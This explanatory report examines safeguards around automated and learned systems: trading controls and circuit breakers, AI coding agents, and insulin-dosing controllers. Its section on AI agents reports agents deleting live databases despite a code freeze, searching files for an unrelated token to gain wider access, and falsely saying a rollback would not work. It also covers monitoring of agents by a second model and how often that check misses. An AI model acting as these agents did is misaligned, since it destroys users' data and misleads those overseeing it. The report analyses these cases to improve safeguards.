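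Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a connected limit of $2 million would have stopped the router within about a second, though a limit that low might have interrupted normal business too often. A limit of $100 million would have stopped it after about 41 seconds. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would then have lost roughly $7 million.

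A stop switch only prevents further harm, like shutting off the insulin pump in Phan and colleagues' experiment. A broker that stops trading still owns whatever its program bought, so the switch has to act while the positions are small enough to sell without a serious loss.

SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, already required such controls. It makes brokers block orders that would exceed preset capital limits, have an implausible price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the company met the rule, but it had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks lost almost $7.5 million by quoting prices based on leftover test data, and the company fixed only that problem.

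Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Some other investors who traded those stocks got a worse price than they otherwise would have, and some got a better one.

Rule 15c3-5 suits learned trading systems in one respect, because a broker can check an order's size without understanding why the program placed it. But a bad trade can pass all checks like this. If a learned system loses money through thousands of ordinary-looking orders, only a limit on its total position or losses would stop it, perhaps after a long time.

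### How exchanges halt trading

Exchanges also need protection against a fault or panic that no single firm can stop. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, describe the price bands that US exchanges introduced in 2013 to prevent such trades. Suppose that a stock has been trading at $100 and that its band is 5% wide on each side:

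1. A central data processor calculates the average price of the stock's trades over the last five minutes. This becomes the reference price, which the processor updates whenever the average has moved by at least 1%.
2. The band runs from $95 to $105, and no exchange may carry out a trade outside it.
3. If even the cheapest seller is asking only $95 and all buyers are bidding less, the stock enters a "limit state".
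4. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $95 within 15 seconds, or the sellers withdraw them, normal trading continues.
5. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the stock declares a pause of five minutes.
6. The stock reopens with an auction, and the auction price becomes the new reference price.

The 15-second wait is meant to filter out false activations, and most limit states ended within that time. Moise and Flaherty, who worked at the SEC, also found that prices tended to return to the old band after a pause. The pause may have given buyers time to arrive, or prices might have recovered anyway.

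A price band pauses trading only when a price moves quickly, so a slow fall doesn't trigger it. If a stock lost 1% a minute, the band would move down with it, and the stock could lose 26% in half an hour without a pause.

The market-wide halt depends on how far the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, has fallen from its previous closing value. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a fall of 7% stops all US share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards, and each can happen only once a day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

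### August 2015: more than a thousand halts in one day

Both kinds of rule went wrong on the morning of 24 August 2015, and exchange-traded funds were affected most. An exchange-traded fund owns a collection of investments, often shares, and its own shares trade on an exchange throughout the day. Trading firms normally keep the fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, but they need current prices for the holdings to do this.

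Many of those prices were missing. The New York Stock Exchange opens stocks partly by hand on volatile days, and after a fall in markets abroad it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35. These figures come from the SEC staff study *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the study's summary. In the first minutes, traders were offering to buy or sell over 90% fewer fund shares than usual near the current price, while trading volume was several times higher than usual.

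The price bands then triggered 1,278 pauses. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, a category that is mostly funds, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). Traders said they couldn't price a fund while the shares it held weren't trading, so they bid less for it and asked more. Repeated pauses in the funds themselves then kept their prices from recovering, said Reggie Browne, who ran fund trading at the broker Cantor Fitzgerald, in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*.

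*The ETF Stress Test of August 24, 2015*, a letter to the SEC from critics of exchange-traded funds, lists 11 trading pauses in a fund of S&P 500 companies chosen for their stable prices. Trading usually resumed for only 15 to 20 seconds before the next pause, and a limit state lasts 15 seconds. Between 9:30 and 10:36, investors could trade the fund for less than four minutes in total. Its price fell as much as 46% below the previous Friday's close.

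One fund that tracks the S&P 500 resumed trading at 9:36, fell to $148 and then climbed to almost $180. The climb triggered another five-minute pause, even though the price was still below Friday's close of about $199. The pause was a false activation, because the price band had formed around a collapsed price and the rule stopped the price from returning to normal.

The letter compares these falls with drops of 4% to 6% in many of the underlying indexes. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the indexes still used Friday's closing prices for shares that hadn't opened. But based on live prices, the S&P 500 fell about 8%, so a fund that lost 46% was still badly mispriced.

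The halts worsened the disorder but didn't start it. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the pauses to a surge in trading combined with a withdrawal of traders willing to take the other side. A large fund of Nasdaq shares also fell sharply, although all of Nasdaq's shares had opened on time. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no pause.

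The old closing prices also prevented a market-wide halt, much as a sensor reading that was 0.2 seconds old affected the braking car. The official S&P 500 index fell only 5.2%, but with live prices it would have passed the 7% threshold for a halt. Nobody can be sure that the 15-minute halt would have helped.

The exchanges changed the pause rules in response, as the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) records. Previously, other exchanges could resume trading a stock after ten minutes even if its own exchange hadn't reopened it. Now they must generally wait for the reopening price, and nobody may trade without a price band. If a technical fault prevents the reopening, the new band starts from the price limit that caused the pause and is three times as wide for 30 seconds. The changes are meant to avoid repeated pauses, but investors may have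 to wait longer to sell.

### A stop-loss order at a collapsed price

Investors also set their own fallback rules. A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell if the price falls to a chosen level. It is meant to limit a loss, but the usual version does not guarantee a sale price. Once the price reaches the chosen level, the broker sells to the highest bidder, however low the bid.

Theodore Feight, a financial adviser in Michigan, had placed such an order on a fund of US shares. It was supposed to sell at $108.69, about 14% below Friday's close, but it sold at $87.32. The fund ended the day at $121.18, according to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in A Wealth of Common Sense's *The ETF Flash Crash* (2015).

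For an investor with 1,000 shares, the sale would have raised $87,320, while the shares would have been worth $121,180 if kept. Of the $33,860 difference, the investor would have lost $12,490 even by selling at the intended price, because the fall was temporary. The investor would have lost the other $21,370 because there were no buyers at that price.

The investor could have added a minimum price of, say, $105. The table compares the results on 24 August with an invented case in which the price drops straight past $105 and stays at $80.

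| Instruction | Price recovers, as on 24 August | Price stays at $80 |
|---|---|---|
| No stop-loss order | Shares worth $121,180 | Shares worth $80,000 |
| Ordinary stop-loss order | $87,320 in cash | $87,320 in cash |
| Stop-loss order with a $105 minimum | $105,000 in cash | Shares worth $80,000 |

With the minimum price, the order stays unfilled during the collapse and sells when the price climbs back to $105. In a lasting crash, it may never sell, leaving the investor unprotected. The investor has to choose between these risks before knowing whether the price will recover.

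InvestmentNews reported that Feight's clients lost $5.5 million within three minutes of the opening. Another adviser, Paul Schatz, suspected that the low prices were an error and tried to buy, but prices recovered before he could finish typing his orders. Recognizing a false activation does not help if the market moves faster than a person can act.

### China's four-day rule

China introduced a market-wide trading halt on 1 January 2016, after its main share index, the CSI 300, lost 45% in three months of 2015. A 5% move in either direction stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day.

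Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached the 5% threshold at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and by 1:33 the index had fallen 7% and the market closed. On 7 January, the first halt came at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. Investors could trade for only about 13 minutes that day.

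The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days. It said the rule had amplified the market's swings instead of calming them, according to the *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016) of BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies.

The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the US. Investors still holding shares when the first halt began had good reason to fear that a small further fall would close the market for the day, and the halt gave them 15 minutes to consider that risk.

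### Does an approaching halt speed up selling?

A trader who needs to sell would normally spread the sales over time. If a trading halt is close, the trader sells early to avoid being unable to sell later, and the extra selling makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994.

Jian and colleagues tested for the magnet effect in second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures, which are contracts on the future value of a share index. As the index fell towards the threshold for a trading halt, sudden price jumps became more likely, especially downward ones. Demand for immediate trades also rose, but the supply of offers to meet it didn't. A similar market move in a comparison period without the rule didn't have this effect on jumps. But ordinary volatility and the chance of a further price fall didn't rise near the threshold,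 so only one of their three tests supports the magnet effect. The rule was also in force for just four days, so they had very little data.

Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* summarises a study of US futures prices from 2013 to 2020 by Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, and three co-authors. As the market approached the threshold for a trading halt, prices became more volatile and more likely to fall, and trading increased. The researchers' mathematical model, which compares a market with and without a halt, predicts the same pattern.

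The US data are hard to interpret because bad news alone could make prices more volatile when the market is close to a 7% fall, and there was no US market without the rule to compare with. Chen's team also found that volatility rose, where Jian and colleagues found no increase. The two results may be closer than they appear, because Jian and colleagues removed sudden jumps from their measure.

Results from older studies are also mixed, and Jian and colleagues list several that found the effect and several that didn't. Most of these studies concern price limits on single stocks, because market-wide halts are rare. The US rule for market-wide halts dates from 1988 and stopped trading only once before 2020, in October 1997.

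### The four US halts of March 2020

On four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the US stock market fell 7%, which triggered a trading halt each time. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group, made up of the exchanges, the brokers' self-regulator FINRA and advisers from large financial firms, recorded what happened.

| Date | Time of the halt | After trading resumed | Change at the close |
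|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | Rose at first, then fell | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | Rose somewhat, then fell | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | Opened lower, recovered, then fell late in the day | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | Fell further, then rose | −5.2% |

The market never reached the 13% threshold, so there was no rapid second halt like China's. The working group concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. Its members were judging their own rule, but the closing figures partly support their conclusion.

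WFE Research, part of the exchanges' international industry body, studied trading around the four halts and found evidence against the magnet effect. Traders tended to trade less aggressively just before a halt, and prices steadied afterwards. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy found mixed evidence. Falls seemed to accelerate towards the threshold, but the market then settled near a 7% loss on three of the four days.

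*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares stock trading before and after the halts. Just after reopening, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen furthest. Its overall conclusion favours the halts.

March 2020 is a poor test of the magnet effect, because three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening. On 16 March, the index crossed the threshold after one second, so share traders had no time to react to an approaching halt. Much of the pressure had built up overnight, when futures had reached their own 5% limit and could fall no further. The market approached the threshold slowly only on 18 March, when it took about two hours.

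The evidence therefore suggests that the effect depends on how the halts are designed. It is most plausible where the market can reach the first threshold on an ordinary bad day and a second threshold, which triggers a longer halt, is close to the first, as in China. With the US threshold of 7%, the effect is probably weaker, and the studies don't establish whether it exists. Chen recommends wider thresholds in markets that are naturally more volatile.

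Chen also doubts that the US halts of 2020 were needed, since the market showed no obvious signs of breaking down beforehand. He would prefer regulators to look for direct evidence of disorderly trading rather than rely on the size of the fall. That might avoid some unnecessary halts, but disorder is much harder to define than a 7% fall, and investors would find halts harder to predict.

### Practising for halts that have never happened

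The US market had never reached the 13% or 20% threshold when the working group reported in 2021. The industry tests those parts of the rule with simulated halts. While preparing for a test in 2019, it discovered that one of the central data systems would have rejected the official closing prices of many stocks after a 20% fall. Engineers fixed this in March 2020, the month of the four real halts.

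Futures and shares also had different limits until October 2020, when the Chicago futures exchange CME raised its overnight limit from 5% to 7% to match the share market. CME also began reopening share-index futures after a halt five minutes before shares reopen, so that investors have some current prices to go by.

The working group wanted major trading firms to join at least one test a year and confirm that they could receive halt messages and then send orders as usual. When the SEC made the market-wide rule permanent in 2022, the exchanges also committed to joining every industry-wide test and to writing a report analysing each real halt.

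Such tests are particularly important for a learned trading system because it has few real halts to learn from. From 1988 to the end of 2020, the US market-wide rule stopped trading five times, and four of those halts fell within ten days of the same crisis. A system trained on that record could easily mistake how markets behaved in one unusual fortnight for how they normally behave after a halt. Simulated halts can test whether the system stops and restarts correctly, but not how it and its competitors would trade with real money in the first minutes after a 13% fall.

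## AI agents that deleted live data, and the backups meant to restore it

Knight Capital couldn't undo its trades, but a company that loses data can restore it if a copy survives. Two AI agents working directly on customers' computer systems deleted live databases without permission, one in July 2025 and the other in April 2026. Both companies got their data back, though one spent a weekend believing that three months of records were gone.

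At the centre of such an agent is a language model, a learned system that generates text. Ordinary software around the model carries out the actions:

1. The software sends the model the user's request, any standing instructions and a record of the work so far.
2. The model generates a command, such as one that lists files or deletes a table.
3. The software runs the command, using whatever access the user has given it, and adds the result to the record.
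4. The cycle repeats until the model reports that the task is finished.

A long task can take hundreds of commands. The model can't delete anything directly, so every deletion passes through software that could block it.

### Instructed rules and enforced rules

An instructed rule is text given to the model, such as "never change the live database". It makes a forbidden command less likely, but the model may still generate one. With an enforced rule, the surrounding software blocks the command. For example, if the agent's account has no permission to change the live database, the database rejects the attempt. As in the Simplex architecture, safety then doesn't depend on the learned part working correctly.

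| Safeguard | What it relies on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | The model | The model generates the forbidden command anyway |
| Approval prompt | A person | The person approves without reading |
| Restricted permissions | The service that holds the data | The agent finds a password with wider access |
| Separate test copy | The service that holds the data | The test copy and the live system share a database or a password |
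| Restorable backup | Whoever stores the copy | The same command deletes it, or nobody knows it exists |

Software can enforce a rule only if the rule is precise enough for it to check, such as "no deletions in this database". "Don't delete anything important" is too vague for that and can only be given to the agent as an instruction.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit's customers build apps by telling an agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, tried this in July 2025. SaaStr reports that after nine days the agent deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and almost as many companies.

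Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters, but Replit offered no way to enforce the freeze. The agent could reach the live data because Replit used one database for both testing and live use, which Lemkin hadn't realised.

Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, attributed the deletion to panic after some database queries came back empty. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because the model generated it afterwards, in reply to an accusing question, and it need not match what produced the command.

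The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, would not work. That was false, and Lemkin recovered the data. Neon, which supplied Replit's database technology, had already described a Replit feature that restored an app's code and data together. According to SaaStr, the agent could not access Replit's backup documentation, so it probably had nothing to base its answer on.

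The Stack called the incident overblown and suggested that Lemkin hadn't read the manual. The criticism is partly fair, since the backup existed and worked, but a less persistent customer might have believed the agent and given up on restoring the data. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge an agent that told him the same thing.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". Within 72 hours he announced separate databases for testing and live use, better rollbacks and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. SaaStr welcomed these measures but doubted that planning mode was a true code freeze.

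Under the current rules in Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can read a copy of the live data but can't change the live database. It can still change the structure of the test database, and Replit applies those changes to the live one when the user publishes a new version. If the agent has renamed a column, the user must confirm the new name at a prompt when publishing, or Replit drops the live data in that column. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, the user can then restore the database to any moment in the past seven or 28 days, depending on the plan.

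### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes the software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates the deletion to 24 April 2026, a Friday. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

1. While working on a routine task in a test copy of the system, the agent ran into a mismatch in login details.
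2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. To do so, it searched for an API token, a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file.
4. It sent Railway a single deletion command. The volume held the live database, and Railway's system deleted it without asking for confirmation.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions.

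When Crane later asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a standing instruction not to run destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and this deletion didn't go through it. A sensible employee would have understood the rule's purpose, but a model could have obeyed its exact wording and still deleted the database. Cursor also advertised guardrails that can stop commands from destroying live systems, but they evidently didn't stop this one.

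On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the companies rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reports that this took two days without a break. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway recovered the data on Sunday, apparently in full.

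The lasting harm was therefore mostly extra work and disruption, which Crane hasn't quantified. Much of it fell on small rental companies, which according to Crane had no idea such a failure was possible.

### Where PocketOS and Railway disagree

Railway published its own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), and its chief executive, Jake Cooper, gave ABC News a statement, which appears in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). The two companies agree on the command and the token but disagree about the protections around them.

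| Question | Crane's post | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| Could the token have had narrower permissions? | No, every token gave full access | Yes, but the setup steps didn't make the choice obvious |
| What happened to the backups? | They were in the same volume and disappeared with it | They only looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site |
| Was there any protection against accidental deletion? | None | A 48-hour delay on the website, but not on the older interface that the agent used |
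| How fast was the response? | No answer on recovery after more than 30 hours | Data restored 30 minutes after Cooper and Crane connected |

The recovery shows that Railway was right about the backups, at least in that a copy survived. But Crane had good reason to think otherwise. Railway's guide to the feature, *Backups*, still included the line "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" in December 2026. Backups that one command can delete along with the original are vulnerable to a common-cause failure, and customers who can't see any other copy will plan as if there were none.

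The two accounts of the response time can both be true. Crane later told ABC News that Cooper acted quickly once he learned of the problem. But a half-hour restoration is still little help to a rental company on Saturday morning if the person who can get the data restored doesn't hear about the loss until Sunday.

Crane admitted that keeping a key to the live system on a company computer was a mistake, and Railway conceded that the easiest way to create a token gave the token more access than the job required. Tom's Hardware had heard nothing from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

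### What a 48-hour delay covers

Railway says it has since extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion, including deletions of backups, but a customer's experience two months later casts some doubt on this. In June, the customer asked Railway's support forum to restore a project deleted by typed command (whoszsubham, 2026, *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*). The customer was told that such deletions take effect "immediately and permanently" and that the delay applies only on the website. The change may have covered single volumes but not whole projects, or the reply may have been out of date.

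The delay also doesn't cover deletions inside a database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad described losing a business's bookings and financial records this way and asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The accepted answer was that Railway's safeguards cover the loss of a volume, but not a valid command that empties the database within it. An agent with ordinary access to a database could send such a command without a stray token.

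Even where the delay applies, someone has to notice the loss before the delay ends. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours have passed. Replit keeps a removed live database for seven days, which would cover a weekend. A longer delay uses more storage and keeps data that a customer may have had good reason to erase.

### Do people read approval prompts?

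Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a code sent to a phone. This would probably have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because a request to delete a live database is rare and alarming. Confirmation requests work less well when they are frequent.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before every command and every change to a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research firm pay 1,053 testers to do coding work, and one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when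 it appeared after 50 or more prompts, a lapse of attention much like that of people who monitor reliable automation.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer would be with a live database. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it was promoting an alternative called auto mode, in which a second language model checks the agent's riskier commands and blocks those that look destructive or that the user hasn't authorised. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

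Adding human review of the commands would have helped little. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If the testers and the check had failed independently, these shares would have been about equal. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to spot too, like the hard inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

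The check does less well on mistakes that agents have actually made. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of an earlier version on 52 actions that went beyond what Anthropic's employees had authorised. That version missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. To make this less likely, the designers withhold the agent's own messages from the checking model, so that those messages can't lead it to approve an action wrongly.

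Auto mode is designed to block, among other behaviours, an agent searching through files for other tokens after a login error. That behaviour closely resembles the PocketOS case, but PocketOS was using Cursor, so this check wasn't in place.

### The case for fewer prompts

A developer who has to approve every command can't leave an agent to work alone. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 commands, of which ten are dangerous. At five seconds each, reading all the prompts would take about 14 hours. In Anthropic's earlier test, the automatic check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary commands, so here it would block about 40 harmless ones. It would also block eight of the dangerous commands and let the other two through. Blocking a harmless command usually does little harm, because the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the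 user.

People also respond to constant prompts by switching them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled, so without an automatic check, many users would realistically have none. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though this may be because the keenest users adopted it first.

One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when needed, but goes back to approving each step when the work affects other teams. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That seems sensible if such reviews are rare enough to get proper attention. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users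 surely reject some plans over taste rather than danger, but the higher rate suggests that they do read a request to approve a whole task.

### Spending limits for agents that buy things

A spending limit for an agent that makes purchases can be an instruction, such as "Don't spend more than $200", or an enforced rule. If the card issuer declines any charge that would take the month's total above $200, the limit holds whatever the model generates.

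The limit has to apply to the total as well as to each purchase. If the only limit were $50 per purchase, an agent stuck in a loop could place a $40 order 100 times and spend $4,000. A monthly cap of $200 would stop it after five orders. Knight Capital's router lost money in a similar way, through many orders that each passed the checks.

The user might let the agent make purchases of up to $20 without asking, confirm each purchase from $20 to $200, and rely on the card issuer to block anything larger. If the agent makes 30 small purchases and two larger ones in a month, the user sees two prompts instead of 32 and is more likely to read them. The prompt should come from the shop or the card issuer, because an agent that can press "confirm" in the user's browser can approve its own purchase.

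All of this assumes that the agent has only one way to pay. If the browser also stores a second card that has no limit, the agent may use it when the first payment fails, much as the agent at PocketOS used a token from an unrelated file.

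## Automated insulin delivery: trying a learned controller on patients who agreed

The car rental companies did not know that an AI agent could delete their bookings. Medical researchers must explain the risks of a learned controller before trying it on people, and anyone can refuse. Automated insulin delivery is a good test of how much informed consent protects people, both during a trial and after the device is on sale.

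People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves sugar from the blood into cells. An automated system, or artificial pancreas, has a sensor that measures glucose (blood sugar) every few minutes, software that calculates a dose, and a pump that delivers it under the skin. The usual target range for glucose is 70 to 180 mg/dL.

Too much insulin can cause a seizure, coma or death, and too little can cause dehydration and diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can also kill. Recalled This Week's *Medtronic MiniMed 720G Insulin Pump Recall* (2026) reproduces these warnings from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The recall concerned pumps that delivered too much or too little insulin depending on how high the user held them.

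### Why the dose is hard to get right

Insulin from a pump takes effect over several hours, while a meal raises glucose much faster. Marc Breton, who develops automated insulin delivery systems at the University of Virginia, called this mismatch the central difficulty in a talk summarised in Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Day #2 Highlights* (2026). Glucose rises too high after a meal even if the user takes insulin on time, and software that waits for the rise delivers insulin even later.

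The delay also makes it easy to give too much insulin. In an invented example, one unit lowers a person's glucose by 40 mg/dL over four hours, with a quarter of the effect in the first hour. At 240 mg/dL, with a target of 120, the right dose is three units. An hour later the reading is 210. Software that used only this reading would give (210 − 120) / 40 = 2.25 more units, and glucose would eventually fall to 30 mg/dL, which can be fatal. The correct second dose is zero, because 2.25 units of the first dose are still active.

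### The layers around the dosing software

A dose limit protects the patient even when the software miscalculates. If the pump caps active insulin at three units, it delivers only 0.75 of the 2.25 units in the example, and glucose levels off at a safe 90 mg/dL. *Algorithms for a Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* (Bequette, 2013) lists the ability to set such limits among the main advantages of model predictive control, which forecasts the effects of possible doses and picks the best. But after a large meal that needs eight units, the same limit would keep glucose high for hours.

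The next layer reduces or suspends insulin when the software predicts low glucose. Control-IQ+, the dosing software in Tandem pumps (Tandem Diabetes Care, 2025), does this and also gives extra doses when it predicts high glucose. As in Phan and colleagues' simulated pancreas, suspension has to start early because it can't remove insulin already delivered. The predictor can also be learned. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven randomised trials, including one in which a neural network decided when to suspend insulin. Both systems in that trial used the same network, so comparing them couldn't show whether the network made patients safer.

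If the sensor stops sending readings, the pump returns to a preset rate, which a clinician has usually helped to choose. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* reports a 12-day trial with 36 adults in which the automation worked 90.2% of the time, leaving about 2.4 hours a day for ordinary pump delivery. Because this backup runs so often, a fault in it should come to light much sooner than one in a rarely used backup such as an emergency brake.

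The last layer is the patient, who can respond to an alarm by eating sugar, injecting insulin by hand or replacing the pump. Patients also override doses they distrust. In one trial that Rodrigues and colleagues review, people accepted 79% of the meal doses suggested by an adaptive calculator, compared with 94% of those from an ordinary one. Their glucose control didn't improve. Hospital doctors in another trial accepted 98.9% of a learned system's suggestions. They may have been right to, since the patients' glucose was about as well controlled as when senior specialists set the doses.

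### A neural network that copies an older controller

In 2024, Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia published what Kovatchev calls the first clinical trial of a data-driven artificial pancreas. They trained a neural network to give the same doses as a model predictive controller that already worked, using about 4.5 million simulated days of that controller's operation with varied bodies and habits. The network needs about a sixth of the computing time, so it could run on the small processor inside a pump, according to *UVA Study Adds Artificial Intelligence Software to Artificial Pancreas* (Swenson, 2024).

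Fifteen adults stayed at a hotel and used each controller for 20 hours, in random order. This crossover design compares each person with themselves, so differences between people don't affect the comparison, though differences between days still can. Rodrigues and colleagues report the results.

| | Neural network | Original controller |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 70 to 180 mg/dL | 86.08% | 87.25% |
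| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.88% | 1.79% |
| Average glucose | 130.0 mg/dL | 132.3 mg/dL |
| Computing time per dose | 1.4 ms | 8.3 ms |

After statistical adjustment, the difference in time in range was 0.63 percentage points. When given identical inputs, the two controllers' doses differed by an average of 0.031 units per hour. There were no adverse events.

The trial mainly tested whether the network matched the original controller, and on ordinary days it did. The average difference was 0.031 units, but the network could still give a very different dose on a rare input. It also reproduces the original's mistakes, so running the original alongside it would catch only copying errors, and a pump too small to run the original couldn't make that check.

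Kovatchev's team acknowledged that nobody can easily follow how a neural network arrives at a dose, and called for external safety supervision. The supervisor would do what the monitor does in the Simplex architecture.

### Trials in 2025 and 2026

The Virginia researchers have since put neural networks into AIDANET, a system meant to work without the user announcing meals. Breton says AIDANET keeps the core safety protections of existing systems.

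*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) describes a pilot in which six adults used a version of the network small enough for current pumps. It takes up 11 kilobytes, compared with about 3,500 for its predecessor. Over a week at home, the adults' glucose was in range 66.4% of the time, up from 63.3% in a week with their usual treatment. Time below range rose from 0.9% to 1.6%, or from about 13 to 23 minutes a day. With six people, either difference could easily be due to chance.

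A larger trial at three sites compared a week on AIDANET with a week of usual treatment in 34 adolescents and adults. AIDANET met the trial's criterion, that average glucose be at most 10 mg/dL worse than with usual treatment, without any mealtime doses from the users. But Breton says people who announce meals generally get better results. MiniMed, a pump manufacturer, reported the same for Vivera, an algorithm that adapts to its user. Fourteen adults had glucose in range 83% of the time when they announced every meal and 74% when they announced none.

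The next step is a module trained by reinforcement learning to give early doses for meals. This is a bigger change than copying an older controller, because the module has no existing controller's doses to match. UVA School of Medicine's *New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (2025) announced a first trial with 16 adults. *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming* describes a second trial that the university has since planned, with 50 participants and running until April 2027.

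### How researchers limit the risk to participants

Researchers start with simulated patients. Sun (2019), in *A dual mode adaptive basal-bolus advisor based on reinforcement learning*, tested a learned dosing system on 100 virtual adults that the FDA accepts for this purpose. The test covered three simulated months per adult, or about 9,000 days of treatment, without risk to real patients. The virtual adults ate at irregular times and varied in their response to insulin. But the simulation included only problems the researchers had programmed, which did not include a broken pump.

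Simulations helped the Virginia team get the FDA's permission to try the reinforcement-learning module on people, which they planned in three steps:

1. Participants use the existing AIDANET at home for a week, which gives a baseline.
2. They stay at a supervised site and use the old and new versions for 18 hours each.
3. They use the new version at home while staff monitor them remotely.

All the participants had used automated insulin delivery before, so they knew what low blood sugar felt like and how to take over from the controller. Their experience made the trial safer but less informative about beginners.

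An ethics committee reviews the plan beforehand, and participants give informed consent. *Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes* draws on a trial of a conventional closed-loop system that recruited patients aged 10 to 16 within three weeks of diagnosis. Parents consented for those under 16, who also gave written assent.

The same article explains that two years later, families who wanted to continue had to consent again. Their second decision was probably better informed, because by then they had lived with both the disease and the device.

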